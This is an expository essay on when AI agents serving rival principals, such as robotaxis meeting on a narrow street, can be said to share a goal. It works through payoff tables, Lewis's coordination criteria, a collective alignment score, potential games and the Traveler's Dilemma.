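# Common-interest settings among AI agents that serve different principals, with self-driving cars on shared roads as the example

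## Agents, principals and what it means to share a goal

Two driverless taxis from rival companies meet head-on in a street where parked cars leave room for only one to pass. If one waits, both get through within seconds. If both wait, neither moves, and if both drive on, they collide. *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* (Thompson, 2025) describes such a meeting in Austin that took five minutes to resolve. The companies compete for passengers, but on that street their interests nearly coincide, because a crash would hurt either company far more than getting through first could help it.

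Researchers who study multiple AI systems in a shared environment use cases like this one to ask when agents that serve different people can count as sharing a goal, and what can still go wrong when they do. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) consider two self-driving cars on the same road close enough to sharing a goal. Their passage on the cars is two sentences long and leaves most of the argument unstated.

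### Principals and agents

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent is the system that chooses the actions, here the software that drives the car. In law, the agent is usually a human being, such as someone who sells a house for its owner. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), legal agency is a fiduciary relationship, meaning one of trust, that arises when the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software gives no such agreement, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out, and it does not owe anyone a human agent's duty to act only for the principal's benefit. Instead, developers tie a driving system to its principal by choosing which outcomes the system treats as good or bad, and they may choose badly.

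*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a control failure, an agent does something its own principal would not want, as when a car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the coast road. In a cooperation failure, the agents' combined choices produce a poor result even if each agent serves its principal faultlessly, as when two cars pick the same road and slow each other down. Either failure can come from the agents' preferences or from their lack of skill. The narrow street example concerns cooperation, so it helps to assume that each car's software weighs outcomes just as its principal would. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome here means only that its software acts to bring it about.

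### The narrow street as a game

In game theory, a game consists of the choices open to each player and a number for each player, called the payoff, for every combination of choices. On the narrow street, each car either goes or waits, which makes four combinations. Seconds of delay are a convenient unit for the payoffs, which are then losses, so smaller numbers are better.

| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
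|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | Crash: A loses 1,000,000, B loses 1,000,000 | A loses 0, B loses 5 |
| Car A waits | A loses 5, B loses 0 | A loses 30, B loses 30 |

These figures are illustrative, and their order and rough proportions matter more than their exact values. A million seconds is about eleven and a half days, which is perhaps reasonable for a dented taxi that needs repairs but far too low for a death. The thirty seconds represent a standoff that eventually ends; the five minutes in Austin would put 300 in that cell. For each car, a standoff is six times as bad as letting the other pass, and a crash is 200,000 times as bad.

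An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose A goes and B waits. A loses nothing and cannot do better. B loses 5, but would lose a million if it went too. This is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the case where B goes and A waits. If both cars wait, they are not in equilibrium, because either could cut its loss from 30 to 0 by going. If both go, they are not in equilibrium either, because each would lose only 5 by waiting.

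Leaving aside cars that choose at random, the street has two equilibria, one where A goes first and one where B does. Both are good, with the cars losing five seconds between them. But if each car acts on a different equilibrium, they either both go and crash or both wait and stand still.

### Identical goals and mirror-image goals

Dafoe and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort games by how far the players' payoffs move together. In games of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others', while in games of pure conflict, such as chess, it lowers the other player's. Mixed-motive games are a broad class between these two, in which the players' preferences partly overlap and partly conflict. If only the ranking of outcomes counts, there are 144 distinct games for two players with two choices each, and in the overwhelming majority of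 them the players have some interest in common. Because some overlap is so common, the fact that two self-driving cars both prefer to avoid a crash is only weak evidence that they have the same goal.

The phrase "the same goal" is ambiguous. Hammond and colleagues distinguish identical goals from symmetric ones, using the example of a prize. Two agents competing for one prize both want "to win it", but their goals are only symmetric. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, one agent gets 1 and the other gets 0, so they rank the outcomes in opposite order. Two teammates who win or lose the prize together either both get 1 or both get 0, so they rank the outcomes alike and their goals are identical. Hammond and colleagues think identical goals are rare among humans, since even members of one sports team may care who scores the winning point, whereas a developer can give several AI agents precisely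 the same goal.

The cars on the narrow street are partly like the rivals for the prize. Swapping their names leaves the table unchanged, so their situations are symmetric, and both can naturally be described as wanting to get through quickly and safely. But each car's number in the table counts its own delay. The four outcomes form six pairs, and the cars agree on which outcome is better in five of them. Both prefer an orderly passage, whichever car goes first, to a standoff or a crash, and both prefer a standoff to a crash. They disagree only on whether A or B should go first.

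On the strict definition that makes the street a mixed-motive setting. It is a common-interest setting only in a looser sense, in which the agents rank the outcomes in the same way or nearly so, and everything then depends on what "nearly" means. (One attempt to pin it down is the collective alignment score, a number that equals 1 only when preferences are identical.)

If each car's software instead counted the other's delay as its own, every cell would hold one number for both cars: 5 when one goes and the other waits, 60 for the standoff, and 2,000,000 for the crash. The two cars would then have identical goals. The number would be the same whichever car went first, but they would still need a way to settle which one does.

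### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal miss their best available outcome because their actions do not fit together. Hammond (2023), in a talk also titled *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, described it as everyone being on the same team but, for whatever reason, being unable to work together.

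Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. "Conflict" is much broader here than in ordinary speech, and includes both wars and cases where fishermen empty a lake without ever arguing.

Collusion is cooperation that is unwelcome, typically because it comes at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Rival robotaxi companies might conceivably collude over fares, but everybody wants the companies' cars to cooperate on the narrow street.

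That leaves miscoordination and conflict, which differ in the cars' goals but look the same on the street. In either case, a standoff or a crash is worse for both cars than letting either one through, so the same two cells of the table are failures. A bystander looking at two stationary taxis could not tell which kind of failure it was.

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Agents with identical goals can coordinate, if they can communicate, by letting one announce its move and the rest follow. Hammond and colleagues note that the leader then has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate. In the table above, an announcement would still work in that a car that believes the other is going does best to wait. But each company would want its own car to make the announcement, so the companies would still be in dispute over the five seconds.

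The route example from Sourbut and colleagues shows how much worse a mixed-motive setting can be. Two cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car that has it to itself, and a coast road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion cuts its value to 3 each; if both take the coast road, they get 0. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, 3 against 2 or 6 against 0. Two competent cars therefore both take it and get 3 each, although they could average 4 by taking turns over many trips. This disappointing outcome is the only equilibrium, and an agent that gets better at pursuing its own payoff only reaches it more reliably. On the narrow street, by contrast, the equilibria are the outcomes worth having, which is a reason to treat it as closer to a coordination problem than to a struggle.

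### One principal or several

The surest way to get agents with identical goals is for one principal to deploy all of them. Hammond and colleagues consider this the most likely source of common-interest settings in practice. A principal may use several agents to work in different places at once, to handle a task too complicated for one agent, or to have spares in case one fails. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a fleet of warehouse robots. If one company owned both taxis on the narrow street and cared only about its fleet's total delay, its engineers could give both cars the summed payoffs of 5, 60 and 2,000,000.

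When agents serve rival companies, nobody combines the companies' interests into a single goal. Sourbut and colleagues model this case as a "delegation game", in which every principal has exactly one agent and leaves all the choices to it. If the agents' goals are nearly identical, that must then be because of the situation itself, which on the road means the harm a crash would cause.

A robotaxi's principal, though, is harder to identify than either model suggests. In Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*, Waymo supplies the driving software for a ride, Jaguar builds the car, and either Uber or Waymo's own app finds the passenger. The passenger chooses the destination, sits through any delay and would suffer any injury, but the company behind the software decides whether the car gives way at a gap.

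Californian regulators assign responsibility to the party that controls how the car drives. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule may, since 1 July 2026, issue a notice to the manufacturer of the autonomous technology. A department spokesman explained in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". British law divides responsibility between one body that answers for how the vehicle drives and a licensed operator that oversees vehicles travelling without a responsible person inside.

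In law, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and under that principal's control, but a robotaxi acts on behalf of one party while under the control of another. In economics, *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) extended principal-agent theory to cases where several principals independently try to influence the same agent, which describes a robotaxi's passenger, operator and manufacturer fairly well.

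Whether two self-driving taxis from the same fleet share a goal depends on who their principals are. They do if the principal is the company. If the principals are the passengers, the taxis serve different people, whose interests conflict over who goes first just as they would if the taxis belonged to rival companies. Some taxis have no passenger. Planning Magazine reports, from data that Waymo filed with Californian regulators, that about 44 per cent of Waymo's vehicle miles in September 2025 were empty. An empty taxi loses almost nothing by waiting five seconds, so it can reasonably let the other go first.

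For two taxis from rival companies, the most workable approach is to treat the company that controls each car's driving software as that car's principal, and to count the passenger's time among the things the company cares about. The principal is then the party that controls whether the car yields, and each car has only one principal.

### The argument in four steps

Spelled out for two such cars, the reasoning of Hammond and colleagues runs as follows.

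1. A crash harms both cars far more than either could gain by competing.
2. Their goals therefore count as identical.
3. What goes wrong between them is therefore miscoordination and not conflict.
4. Such failures should shrink as agents become more capable.

Hammond and colleagues compare the harms explicitly. Their example of competing is a risky overtaking manoeuvre that gets one car slightly ahead, not a dispute over a gap, but as in the table, the car has a few seconds to gain and a great deal to lose. They describe the goals as "sufficiently aligned to be viewed as (approximately) identical" for this reason, but they do not say how lopsided the stakes must be before this holds.

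Hammond and colleagues classify the cars' failures as miscoordination, discussing the cars in that part of their survey and giving a collision as an example. They never argue that the cars could not also be in conflict, so ruling out conflict is a reconstruction of their view. They allow that miscoordination occurs where agents share a substantial interest without having identical goals, and they define conflict as failure in any mixed-motive setting. A standoff between two cars whose goals differ slightly would therefore seem to fit both definitions.

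Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that, in common-interest settings generally, better communication and better reasoning about others will tend to resolve miscoordination, though it may still be a risk in the near term. A footnote contrasts this with conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may bring about worse outcomes because their goals conflict with the result people want. Applying the claim to cars is this report's inference, and the fit is imperfect. Hammond and colleagues expect failures to persist where decisions must be made in a split second or communication is too burdensome, and these conditions are common in driving.

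It matters whether self-driving cars count as fully cooperative, because *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes that setting as "a particularly easy case" that sidesteps much harder problems. Dafoe and colleagues, who wrote about self-driving vehicles some years before Hammond's survey, did not treat driving as easy in this sense. In one of their examples, a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the car commits to moving along and not staying in the lane it has just entered. The two parties want somewhat different things, so they still face a problem of trust even if both want to avoid a crash.

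The weakest step in the argument is inferring that the cars have the same goals because a crash would be so harmful. Both cars rank a crash last, and counting it as a loss of a million seconds makes their payoffs look very similar overall. But that loss doesn't change how each car ranks the other outcomes, and those are the only ones left to choose between once both cars are competent enough never to crash.

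## Measuring how close two agents' goals are

The argument's second step requires that the threat of a crash make the two cars' goals identical for practical purposes. Whether it does depends on how one measures closeness, a question that game theorists and philosophers worked on decades before self-driving cars existed.

### From pure coordination to pure conflict

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) arranged games along a range from pure coordination to pure conflict, with mixtures in between. The background paper for the Nobel Prize in economics (2005), which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, credits him with turning attention away from games such as chess, since almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests. In his 1980 preface, Schelling recalls a scholar who had always known that the two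 kinds of interest could coexist but had assumed that they were separable. They are inseparable on the narrow street, where one car gets to go first only because the other would rather lose five seconds than crash or stand still.

The philosopher David Lewis defined both ends of the range exactly in *Convention* (1969). In a game of pure conflict, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell of the table, and in a game of pure coordination they are equal in every cell. Lewis allows a linear rescaling first, which multiplies all of one player's payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant. In the narrow street table, the two cars rank the two orderly passages in opposite order, so no such rescaling can make their payoffs equal in every cell, and the street falls short of pure coordination.

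Lewis considered only situations in which "coincidence of interest predominates", though agreement need not be perfect. He meant that, after rescaling if necessary, "the differences between different agents' payoffs in any one square" are "small compared to some of the differences between payoffs in different squares". In one of his examples, two people want to meet and care a little about where. Their payoffs differ by at most 0.5 within a square, while payoffs in different squares differ by up to 1.5.

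The crash argument also relies on the difference between the agents being small compared with the difference between outcomes. On the narrow street, the cars' payoffs differ by at most 5 within a cell and by up to 1,000,000 between cells. By Lewis's test, their common interest predominates by a factor of 200,000.

The test is easy to pass, however. Because it uses the word "some", a single outcome that is terrible for everyone is enough, whatever the players think of the other outcomes. The street example would pass even if both cars had perfect brakes and could never collide, because the standoff would still give a ratio of 30 to 5, twice the ratio in Lewis's example. The example fails only if one considers only the two orderly passages, where the ratio is 5 to 5.

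Lewis seems to have wanted something stricter in the end. Coleman explains in *Lewis's Notion of a Convention* that his final definition of a convention requires almost everyone to have approximately the same preferences over all possible combinations of actions. It is doubtful whether the narrow street meets this requirement. The cars agree on five of the six pairs of outcomes, but whether they "approximately" agree on the sixth depends on what we compare five seconds with.

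Lewis also had a criterion that uses only each agent's ranking of the outcomes, so it doesn't depend on how bad a crash is. He called an outcome a coordination equilibrium if no agent would have been better off had any one agent, itself included, acted differently. Both orderly passages qualify, since the waiting car would not have been better off if the other had waited too. The congested motorway in the route example of Sourbut and colleagues does not qualify, because each car would be better off if the other took the coast road.

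### The collective alignment score

Lewis's test leaves the reader to decide what "small" means. Sourbut and colleagues instead calculate a number, which they call collective alignment. Many payoff functions can represent the same preferences. Doubling all of a car's payoffs, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change what the car would choose, so the researchers put every agent's payoffs into a standard form before comparing them.

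The first step is to subtract the mean from each agent's payoffs, so that they average zero. The second is to divide them by their overall size, or norm. Sourbut and colleagues allow several norms, but in their experiments they use the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squares. The third step is to average the agents' rescaled payoffs for each outcome, giving more weight to agents whose payoffs had a larger norm. This average represents an imaginary agent who cares only about the group's total payoff. The last step is to measure how far each agent's rescaled payoffs are from this average, using the same norm, and to subtract the weighted mean of these distances from 1.

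The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the narrow-street example without the crash. The payoffs are the losses from the earlier table with a minus sign.

| | A goes, B waits | B goes, A waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff | 0 | −5 | −30 |
| A, centred (mean −11.67) | 11.67 | 6.67 | −18.33 |
| A, rescaled (norm 22.73) | 0.513 | 0.293 | −0.807 |
| B, rescaled | 0.293 | 0.513 | −0.807 |
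| Group average | 0.403 | 0.403 | −0.807 |

A differs from the average by 0.110 in each of the first two outcomes and not at all in the third, so its distance from the average is √(0.110² + 0.110²), or about 0.156. B is equally far from the average on the other side, so the score is 1 − 0.156, or about 0.84.

With the crash back in the table, the same steps give a score of about 0.999996. If the table has only the two orderly passages, each car's payoffs are the exact reverse of the other's, so the average is zero in both outcomes and the score is 0. The score for the same street can therefore vary across nearly the whole possible range, depending on which outcomes the table includes.

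Before any rescaling, each car's payoffs are 3.54 seconds from the average in all three cases, because the two cars' payoffs differ only in the two passages and always by 5 seconds. The score is 1 minus this distance divided by the norm, so the score changes only because the norm does.

| Outcomes counted | Distance from the average (seconds) | Norm (seconds) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.54 | 866,015 | 0.999996 |
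| All but the crash | 3.54 | 22.7 | 0.84 |
| The two passages | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0 |

Adding the crash raises the score without reducing the cars' disagreement. It gives them more to agree about, so the disagreement becomes a smaller share of the total. A worse crash would raise the score further: if it were ten times as bad, the gap between the score and 1 would shrink to about a tenth of its size. A longer standoff would raise the score for the same reason. If it lasted five minutes, as it did for the taxis in Austin, the score without the crash would be about 0.985 instead of 0.84.

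The route example scores about 0.35 by this method. Sourbut and colleagues get exactly one third for it in an appendix, where they use the largest payoff as the norm to keep the numbers simple. The score separates the motorway from the narrow street, provided that the calculation includes the standoff or the crash.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the score limits how much a group loses because its members cannot all have their favourite outcome at once. If both cars could go first, neither would lose anything, but the best they can actually do is lose an average of 2.5 seconds each. With the Euclidean norm, the theorem's upper bound on this gap is the average norm multiplied by 1 minus the score. On the street, the bound is 3.54 seconds whichever outcomes one counts, so scores of 0.999996 and 0 give the same guarantee.

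The experiments do not show how much a very high score is worth either. Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes, held their three other measures at 0.9, and found that the principals did better as collective alignment rose. But they drew the payoffs from a normal distribution, which would practically never produce one outcome 200,000 times as bad as the matter in dispute. They give no threshold above which goals count as identical, and they prove that a score can be arbitrarily close to 1 in a game whose only equilibrium is bad.

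### Which outcomes should count

The score depends heavily on which outcomes are listed, so the choice of list needs a justification. Sourbut and colleagues reject the idea of counting only equilibria, which rests on the argument that self-interested agents would never end up anywhere else. They want to measure the similarity of the agents' preferences separately from the agents' competence, and in their view how a game turns out does not change how much the players agree. Which outcomes are plausible depends on how well the agents play, so a score based on plausible outcomes would change whenever the agents became more skilful, even if their preferences stayed the same.

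A good reason to use a general-purpose measure is that two clumsy drivers and two expert ones may have the same preferences, and it would be odd to call the experts less aligned because they never crash.

The possibility of a crash also affects the cars' behaviour even if no crash ever happens, because it makes a car wait when it expects the other to go. Deleting the crash from the table changes the game and removes the explanation for why the cars take turns.

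Still, counting every outcome makes a high alignment score too easy to get for the crash argument to rely on it. The two rivals for a prize, for example, have a score of 0. Suppose the building might burn down during the contest, and each rival would lose a million if it did. Counting the fire as a third outcome raises their score above 0.999999, but if neither can start or prevent the fire, they compete for the prize exactly as before. Almost any two enemies have some catastrophe they would both hate, so a score this close to 1 may show only that someone counted that catastrophe as an outcome.

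One compromise is to weight each outcome by how likely it is. Sourbut and colleagues discuss this in an appendix and find it appealing, partly because the distance between two agents then depends directly on the correlation between their payoffs. They object that nobody knows in advance how the agents will play, and that the weights would ignore the agents' preferences about outcomes that never happen.

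Weighting also makes the score sensitive to the probability of very rare crashes. Suppose the cars crash once in a billion meetings and otherwise take turns, with no standoffs. Each car's average loss from crashes is then a thousandth of a second per meeting, which is trivial compared with the five seconds in dispute. The score is still about 0.92, because the Euclidean norm squares the payoffs and so magnifies rare, enormous losses. At one crash in a trillion meetings, it falls to about 0.07. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to know which score applies to two real taxis.

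The choice also matters when estimating alignment from data. Sourbut and colleagues compute the score from the outcomes in a sample, and find alignment much easier to estimate than capability. A sample from two competent fleets might contain thousands of orderly passages, a few standoffs and no crashes. The estimate would then leave out crashes, the outcome on which the argument for identical goals depends.

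The score shows that the cars agree on nearly everything that matters to them, but it gives less support than its six decimal places suggest for inferring identical goals from the fact that a crash is harmful. The figures 0.84 and 0 are more informative about what the cars will do once both can be relied on to avoid a crash.

### Potential games

Lewis's test and the alignment score both use every outcome in the table, but a car deciding what to do compares only the outcomes it can reach by changing its own choice. Neither car can change "A goes first" to "B goes first" alone, because both would have to change their choices. The cars disagree only about which of these two outcomes is better, so that disagreement never comes up in either car's own decision.

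In a potential game, a concept due to Monderer and Shapley, all players share a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice. The narrow street has such a function. Expressed as a loss, it is 0 for either orderly passage, 30 for the standoff and 999,995 for the crash. If B is going and A switches from waiting to going, A's loss rises from 5 to 1,000,000 and the potential rises by the same amount, from 0 to 999,995. The changes also match for the other three possible switches.

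The cars therefore have the same incentives as two cars with one goal. This supports the second step of the argument better than the size of the loss from a crash does, and it would be equally true if a crash meant a loss of only 100 seconds.

But agents can act according to a shared function and still have different interests. The route example is also a potential game. Its potential, this time expressed as a payoff, is 0 if both cars take the coast road, 6 if they split up and 7 if both take the motorway. The potential is therefore highest when both cars are on the motorway, where they delay each other.

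An exact potential also requires that the players affect one another symmetrically, and vehicles of different kinds often do not. A nearby lorry endangers a small car more than the car endangers the lorry. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) handles this asymmetry with α-potential games, in which the change in a player's own cost and the change in the shared function may differ by up to an error α. If the vehicles' driving policies together minimise the shared function, no vehicle can reduce its cost by more than α by changing its policy alone, because any larger reduction would lower the function too.

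In their model, each vehicle sets its speed or acceleration according to its own position and motion. Part of its cost is private and covers things like control effort, departures from its preferred speed and distance from its destination. The rest comes from the other vehicles. For each of them, the vehicle pays a proximity penalty, which typically grows as the two get closer, multiplied by a weight for how much this vehicle minds being near that one. Hu and colleagues build the shared function by adding up all the private costs and, for each pair of vehicles, the proximity penalty times the average of the pair's two weights. They then prove that

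α ≤ *T* × *K* × *D*,

where *T* is the length of the time period, *K* is the largest possible proximity penalty, and *D* measures asymmetry. To find *D*, one takes a vehicle, adds up the differences between the weight it gives each other vehicle and the weight it gets back, and picks the vehicle with the largest total.

This formula leaves out the private costs, so α is zero as long as the weights match within each pair, even if the vehicles want to go to different places at different speeds. In one simulation, Hu and colleagues had eight vehicles cross a junction without signals, and penalized departures from the target speed thirty times as heavily for vehicles on the major road as for those on the minor road. The leading minor-road vehicles sped up to clear the junction, and those behind them slowed down and waited for the major-road traffic. Because the proximity penalties were symmetric,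 one shared function produced this orderly crossing even though the vehicles' priorities differed greatly.

A severe crash pushes the alignment score towards 1, but here it increases *K*, which loosens the limit on α whenever the weights are unequal. The effect can be large, as the narrow street shows. Suppose that A's principal counts every second double, including those lost in a crash. Neither car would choose differently, but no function now matches both cars' incentives, and the best one is off by about 250,000 seconds. Halving A's numbers brings the error back to zero.

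Hu and colleagues use the same method, giving each vehicle its own scaling factor. They prove that scaling can remove the error completely under two conditions. Whenever one vehicle gives weight to another, the other must give some weight back, and the product of the weights around any loop of vehicles must be the same in both directions. They tested this on nine simulated vehicles of three sizes. A small vehicle might give a large one a weight of about 24 and get about 0.06 in return, yet the weights met both conditions exactly. When the weights were randomly disturbed, one large vehicle could have cut its cost by 65 per cent by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. After rescaling, no vehicle could cut its cost by more than 4 per cent this way, although the three small vehicles could gain slightly more than before.

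Agents can be close to an equilibrium and still do badly as a group. With symmetric weights and no negative costs, Hu and colleagues show that the total cost is at most twice what full cooperation would achieve. With asymmetric weights, the guarantee weakens as the scaling factors spread out. For the nine vehicles of different sizes, before the random disturbance, the total is only guaranteed to be less than about a thousand times the optimum, which is too loose to be useful. The policies also came from a single program that minimised one function for all the vehicles, whereas rival companies develop their software separately.

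### Comparing the payoffs of different principals

The narrow street table measures both cars' losses in seconds, but a second may be worth more to one principal than to the other, for instance if one taxi has a passenger who is late for a flight and the other is empty. We can infer from a company's choices how it ranks outcomes and how strong its preferences are relative to each other, but not whether a five-second loss matters more to it than to its rival.

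Lewis says in a footnote that rescaling keeps his definitions free of "any problematic interpersonal comparison of desirabilities". That is right for the two ends of the range, but his test for the middle depends on which rescalings count as "suitable". In the two orderly passages alone, the cars' interests are directly opposed, and the ratio of the difference between cells to the difference within them is 5 to 5. Shrinking the spread of B's payoffs almost to nothing around −2.5 leaves a difference of about 2.5 within each cell and 5 between cells. The ratio is now nearly two, not far below the three in Lewis's own example, though the cars' interests are as opposed as before.

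The alignment score has a similar weakness. Sourbut and colleagues rescale each agent's payoffs, but then weight them by their original sizes in the group average. If A's payoffs are nine times as large as B's, the score for the two passages rises from 0 to 0.64, even though A and B each still want to go first. The score rises because the group average now mostly reflects A's payoffs.

Sourbut and colleagues recognize that the sizes of the numbers need an interpretation. They suggest that smaller numbers might mean that a principal's preferences matter less, or that the principal would accept a smaller payment to give way. They concede that there may be no common scale for artificial agents, so they rely on improvements that leave nobody worse off, which require no common scale. They treat any further weighting as a choice someone has to make, perhaps through the principals' instructions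 or an exchange rate between goods. Two taxi companies could plausibly use money for this, since both pay for repairs and lose fares when delayed.

For two agents, we can also measure how similar their companies' preferences are without a common scale. Sourbut and colleagues compare an agent with its own principal by subtracting half the distance between their rescaled payoffs from 1, with no weights for size. Applied to the two cars, this method gives the same three scores as before, and multiplying A's payoffs by nine does not change them.

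The first step of the crash argument also doesn't need a common scale. Each company can work out on its own that a crash is 200,000 times as bad as giving way, and that ratio stays the same whatever units it uses. A common scale is needed only when someone has to decide which car should give up the five seconds.

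## Whether nearly identical goals work like identical ones

The third step of the argument is to count whatever goes wrong between the two cars as miscoordination, because their goals are nearly the same. That is reasonable only if agents with slightly different payoffs behave much as they would with identical ones. A short proof suggests that they do, but a theorem by Sourbut and colleagues shows that the assumption can fail badly.

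### A guarantee for small differences

The agents' payoffs can be compared with a single shared payoff, such as their average. If each agent's own payoff is within δ of the shared one in every outcome, then at the outcome with the highest shared payoff, no agent can gain more than 2δ by changing its choice alone.

To prove this, let *u* be the shared payoff and *uᵢ* the payoff of agent *i*. Let *s* be the best shared outcome and *t* any outcome that agent *i* could reach from *s* by itself. Then

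*uᵢ*(*t*) ≤ *u*(*t*) + δ ≤ *u*(*s*) + δ ≤ *uᵢ*(*s*) + 2δ.

The first and last inequalities hold because the agent's payoff is always within δ of the shared one. The middle one holds because no outcome has a higher shared payoff than *s*. This makes *s* an approximate equilibrium, so agents that ignore gains of 2δ or less will stay there.

On the narrow street, the cars' losses differ only in the two orderly passages, where one car loses 0 seconds and the other loses 5, so δ is 2.5. This guarantees that neither car can gain more than 5 seconds by departing from an orderly passage, and that limit doesn't depend on how bad a crash is.

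Neither car can gain by changing its action alone, because the example meets a stricter condition. If every change by a single agent would lower the shared payoff by more than 2δ, that agent's own payoff must fall too, so the outcome is an exact equilibrium. When A goes and B waits, a change by either car would raise the average loss from 2.5 seconds to at least 30. The shared payoff would fall by at least 27.5 seconds, well above the 2δ threshold of 5.

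The proof also works in reverse. If the real agents are in equilibrium, agents with the shared payoff could gain at most 2δ by leaving the same outcome. This is the best support for the third step, because it means that nearly aligned agents can get stuck only at outcomes that perfectly aligned agents would have little reason to leave. But there may be many such outcomes, and the proof doesn't show which one the real agents will reach.

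### The Traveler's Dilemma

In a game the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, tiny differences lead to the worst of these outcomes. In Futility Closet's version, *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2013), an airline has smashed two travellers' identical antiques and asks each traveller separately to claim a value from $2 to $100. If the claims match, both travellers get that amount. If they differ, the traveller who claimed less gets the lower amount plus $2, and the other gets the lower amount minus $2.

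If both travellers claim 100, each gets 100, but a traveller who claims 99 against 100 gets 101. When claims are in whole dollars, claiming 99 never pays less than claiming 100, whatever the other traveller does, and it sometimes pays more. A traveller who cares about every dollar therefore has no reason to claim 100. Once both have ruled out 100, 98 is better than 99 for the same reason, and so on down. The reasoning stops at 2 because a traveller who claimed more against a claim of 2 would get nothing. Both claiming 2 is the only equilibrium, and it pays each of them 2 instead of 100.

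The travellers' interests are still close. Each one's payoff is always within 2 of the lower claim, so we can take the lower claim as the shared payoff and set δ at 2. This guarantees that nobody gains more than 4 by departing from a pair of claims of 100, and the actual gain is only 1. But undercutting by a dollar also lowers the shared payoff by only 1, which is too little to meet the stricter condition. On the narrow street, any departure from a good outcome lowers the shared payoff sharply, whereas the travellers can lower theirs in 98 small steps.

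If both travellers received the lower claim, with no bonus or penalty, their goals would be identical. Every pair of equal claims would then be an equilibrium, because a traveller who raised their claim would change nothing and one who lowered it would hurt both. The two-dollar bonus eliminates all but the worst of these 99 equilibria.

Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to prove that high collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good result. They give each agent *k* possible claims and scale the payoffs so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. In the only equilibrium, the agents fall short of their best joint outcome by 1 − 2/(*k* + 1), which is 0.98 for 99 claims. Their payoffs in any outcome differ by at most 3/(*k* + 1). As *k* grows, this difference approaches 0, so collective alignment approaches 1. But the loss also approaches 1, which is the whole range between the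 worst payoff and the best. This happens even though each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and chooses the best reply to the other.

The same thing happens with Basu's two-dollar bonus. The scores below use the Euclidean norm, as in the calculations for the narrow street.

| Highest claim allowed | Collective alignment | Share of the best joint outcome lost in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
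| 100 | 0.915 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.9915 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.99915 | 99.98% |

Even the first score is higher than the street's 0.84 without the crash, although the street's equilibria are good and the travellers' equilibrium is terrible. Two agents can therefore have a high score and still do worse than they would if their goals were identical.

### Whether agents act on tiny gains

The guarantee and the theorem are compatible because they assume different things about the agents. The theorem applies only to agents that take every available gain, however small. Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's individual capability as the share it captures of the gap between its worst and best replies. Against a claim of $100, the best reply pays $101 and the worst pays $4, a gap of $97. A traveller who stays at $100 gives up $1 of that gap and so has a capability of about 0.99. If both travellers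 have a capability of exactly 1, they can only end up claiming $2.

People often don't behave as strictly as the theorem assumes. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014) explains that the equilibrium doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, but behaviour in laboratory experiments does. Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt ran the best-known test in 1999. Their participants claimed between 80 and 200 cents in each of ten rounds, with a bonus and penalty that ranged from 5 cents in one group to 80 in another. Claims stayed close to the maximum when the bonus was 5 or 10 cents and fell almost to the minimum when it was 50 or 80 cents.

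This makes sense for someone who is unsure what the other person will claim. With a bonus of 5 cents, claiming 80 when the other person claims 200 pays 85 instead of 200, a loss of 115 cents. Claiming 200 when the other person claims 80 pays 75 instead of 80, a loss of only 5. With a bonus of 80 cents, the same low claim pays 160 instead of 200, and the high claim pays nothing instead of 80, so claiming too high loses twice as much as claiming too low.

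People seem to respond mainly to their own incentive. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied each player's bonus and penalty separately, and found that changing a player's own accounted for the whole effect of changing both players'. But when a player's own bonus was low, raising the other player's bonus also reduced the first player's claims. A player who doesn't care about a small bonus may still worry about a partner who cares about a larger one.

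These results support the third step, at least for people, since the participants behaved almost as if they had a common goal when the differences were small. Software may behave differently. A program that maximises its payoff to the last cent will undercut the other player whenever it expects a claim of 100, and two such programs that can predict each other will both make the lowest claim allowed.

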